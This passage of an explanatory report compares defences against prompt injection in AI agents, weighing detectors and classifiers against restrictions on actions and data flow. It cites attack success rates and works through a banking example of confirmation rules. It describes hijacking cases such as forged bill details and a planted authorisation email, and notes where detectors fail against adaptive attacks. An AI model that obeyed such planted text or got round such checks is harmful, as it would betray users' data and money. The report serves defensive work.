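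Neither Progent nor MELON did much against false data, such as the altered dinner bill or an invented balance that triggers a conditional payment. The resulting call uses a permitted tool for a purpose the user requested, so a rule about permitted actions would not block it.

The test does not directly compare scanning with limits on actions, because none of the four text-level defences was a content scanner. A scanner can be much faster than MELON or Task Shield; BrowseSafe-Guard, for example, takes at most about 0.2 seconds per page. But the false correction to the dinner bill contains no command, so a scanner would probably miss it too. The test also used only one inexpensive model and ten cases for each combination of attack and setting.

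### What developers run around their own agents

Anthropic has published the most figures. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, many of its products run the probes described earlier on tool results. The accompanying classifier for tool calls is now on by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Some earlier models have been tested with and without safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.8 working in a browser, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards cut attack success from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%. They helped much less for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where the attacker had many tries. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The models and settings also differ, so the number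 of attempts may explain only part of why safeguards helped less.

The models have also become harder to hijack. The security company Gray Swan tests them with attacks from public competitions, and Anthropic's card reports the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. It was 6.5% for Claude Fable 5, 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, all without safeguards specific to injection. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Those models may or may not have had their developers' safeguards switched on. Other safety classifiers passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model, but attacks succeeded about as rarely in those runs as in the rest.

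Even very low scores depend on the attacks in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful browser attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be about 2%. The same article gives Opus 5 a score of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's later card, which covers 670 more attacks, gives 4.8%.

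A more resistant model also makes successful hijackings rarer, so a smaller share of an action monitor's alerts will be real.

OpenAI puts less weight on scanning. It argues in its March 2026 post that scanners usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. In one attack the post describes, an email about company restructuring told the assistant it was already authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the tests on ChatGPT in 2025.

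OpenAI uses a check called Safe Url to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The check only needs to recognise the outgoing information, not the planted text. OpenAI's post does not give success rates with and without the check. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates against direct injection, but higher rates when the attack arrives through tools or outside content.

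Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) draws on discussions among the forum's security experts. It recommends classifiers on a model's inputs, outputs and activations, and fixed limits on tools and actions that no text can override. It gives no attack success rates, so it is evidence of what the industry recommends, but not of how well Google's or Microsoft's scanners work.

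### Detection or restriction?

Supporters point out that detectors are easy to add. Wang and colleagues found that 22 of the 41 defences attach to an existing agent as a separate component, while 7 require large changes to how the agent is built. Detectors also stop many unsophisticated attacks, which Nasr and colleagues accept even though they defeated most of the defences they tested. With a detector, operators can keep the agent's full range of tools, which is usually why they wanted an agent.

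The other side argues that detection will sometimes fail, so safety has to come from limiting what a hijacked agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum brief describes what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of these is much less useful to a data thief. For example, a mail agent that can send email only to approved recipients cannot forward the inbox to a stranger, regardless of what it reads.

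The CaMeL design restricts the flow of data. It turns the user's request into a program in a limited version of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before each action. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, text in the bill can supply the account number but cannot add a second payment to the program.

Restrictions have gaps too. Jia and colleagues note that an attacker can work entirely within the permitted actions, and that good rules are hard to write when tasks keep changing. Forbidding payments to account numbers from untrusted files would stop the banking agent from paying a new supplier's genuine bill, but allowing them could let it pay a forged one. Rules about actions also don't prevent a slanted summary.

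The two sides disagree mainly about which defenses to rely on, and less about which to install. The side that favors relying on restrictions has the stronger evidence for its choice, because adaptive attackers have beaten detectors that did very well on fixed tests. A cap on payments, for example, limits the loss even if every detector fails. But a useful agent must keep some dangerous permissions, and an alert can help the operator decide when using them needs a person's approval.

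### Asking only about irreversible actions

Asking users to confirm every step works poorly because they stop reading the questions. The Frontier Model Forum brief warns that confirmations that users click through can create an illusion of oversight. Wang and colleagues suggest asking only when a step is both high-stakes and uncertain.

As an invented example, suppose the banking agent handles 10,000 sessions a month, and a hidden instruction hijacks it in 20 of them. The detector flags 80% of the hijacked sessions and 2% of the harmless ones, which gives 16 true alerts and about 200 false ones. The operator treats payments to new payees as irreversible. The agent attempts such a payment in 10% of the harmless sessions and in 15 of the 20 hijacked ones. The example assumes that, within each group, the detector is equally likely to flag sessions with and without such a payment.

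| Rule | Harmless sessions interrupted | Attacker's payments stopped or questioned | Attacker's payments not questioned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop every flagged session | 200 | 12 | 3 |
| Confirm new payees in flagged sessions | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| Confirm every new payee | 998 | 15 | 0 |

If users answer correctly, the second rule catches as many of the attacker's payments as the first with a tenth of the interruptions. If they reject only 10 of the 12 bad payments that the detector flagged, 5 of the attacker's 15 go through, including the 3 that the detector missed.

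Confirming every new payee does better only if users reject more than 10 of the 15. They might not, because only about one question in 68 would involve an attack, compared with three in eight under the second rule. The second rule would probably cause more than 20 false interruptions, since a supplier's honest notice of new bank details is likely to lead to both an alert and a payment to a new payee. An operator could combine the rules by confirming every large payment to a new payee and using alerts only for small ones.

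Suppose the detector flags the electricity bill. The agent can still read it, check the amount and prepare the payment, but the software around the agent holds the payment call until the user answers. Telling the agent in its prompt to ask first would not be enough, because a hijacked agent might ignore it.

The question should show the amount, the account number, the file the number came from and whether the user has paid that account before. The software should take these details from the tool call and the bank's records, not from the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have influenced. The user can then compare the account number with the one on an earlier bill.

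The alert has to stay attached to the session after the agent moves on, since a delayed hijacking may act several steps later. It also has to stay attached to any note the agent saves from the bill, or the same instruction could return in a new session with no warning. The irreversible list should also include actions such as sending an email or opening a web address that contains private data, because nobody can take the information back.
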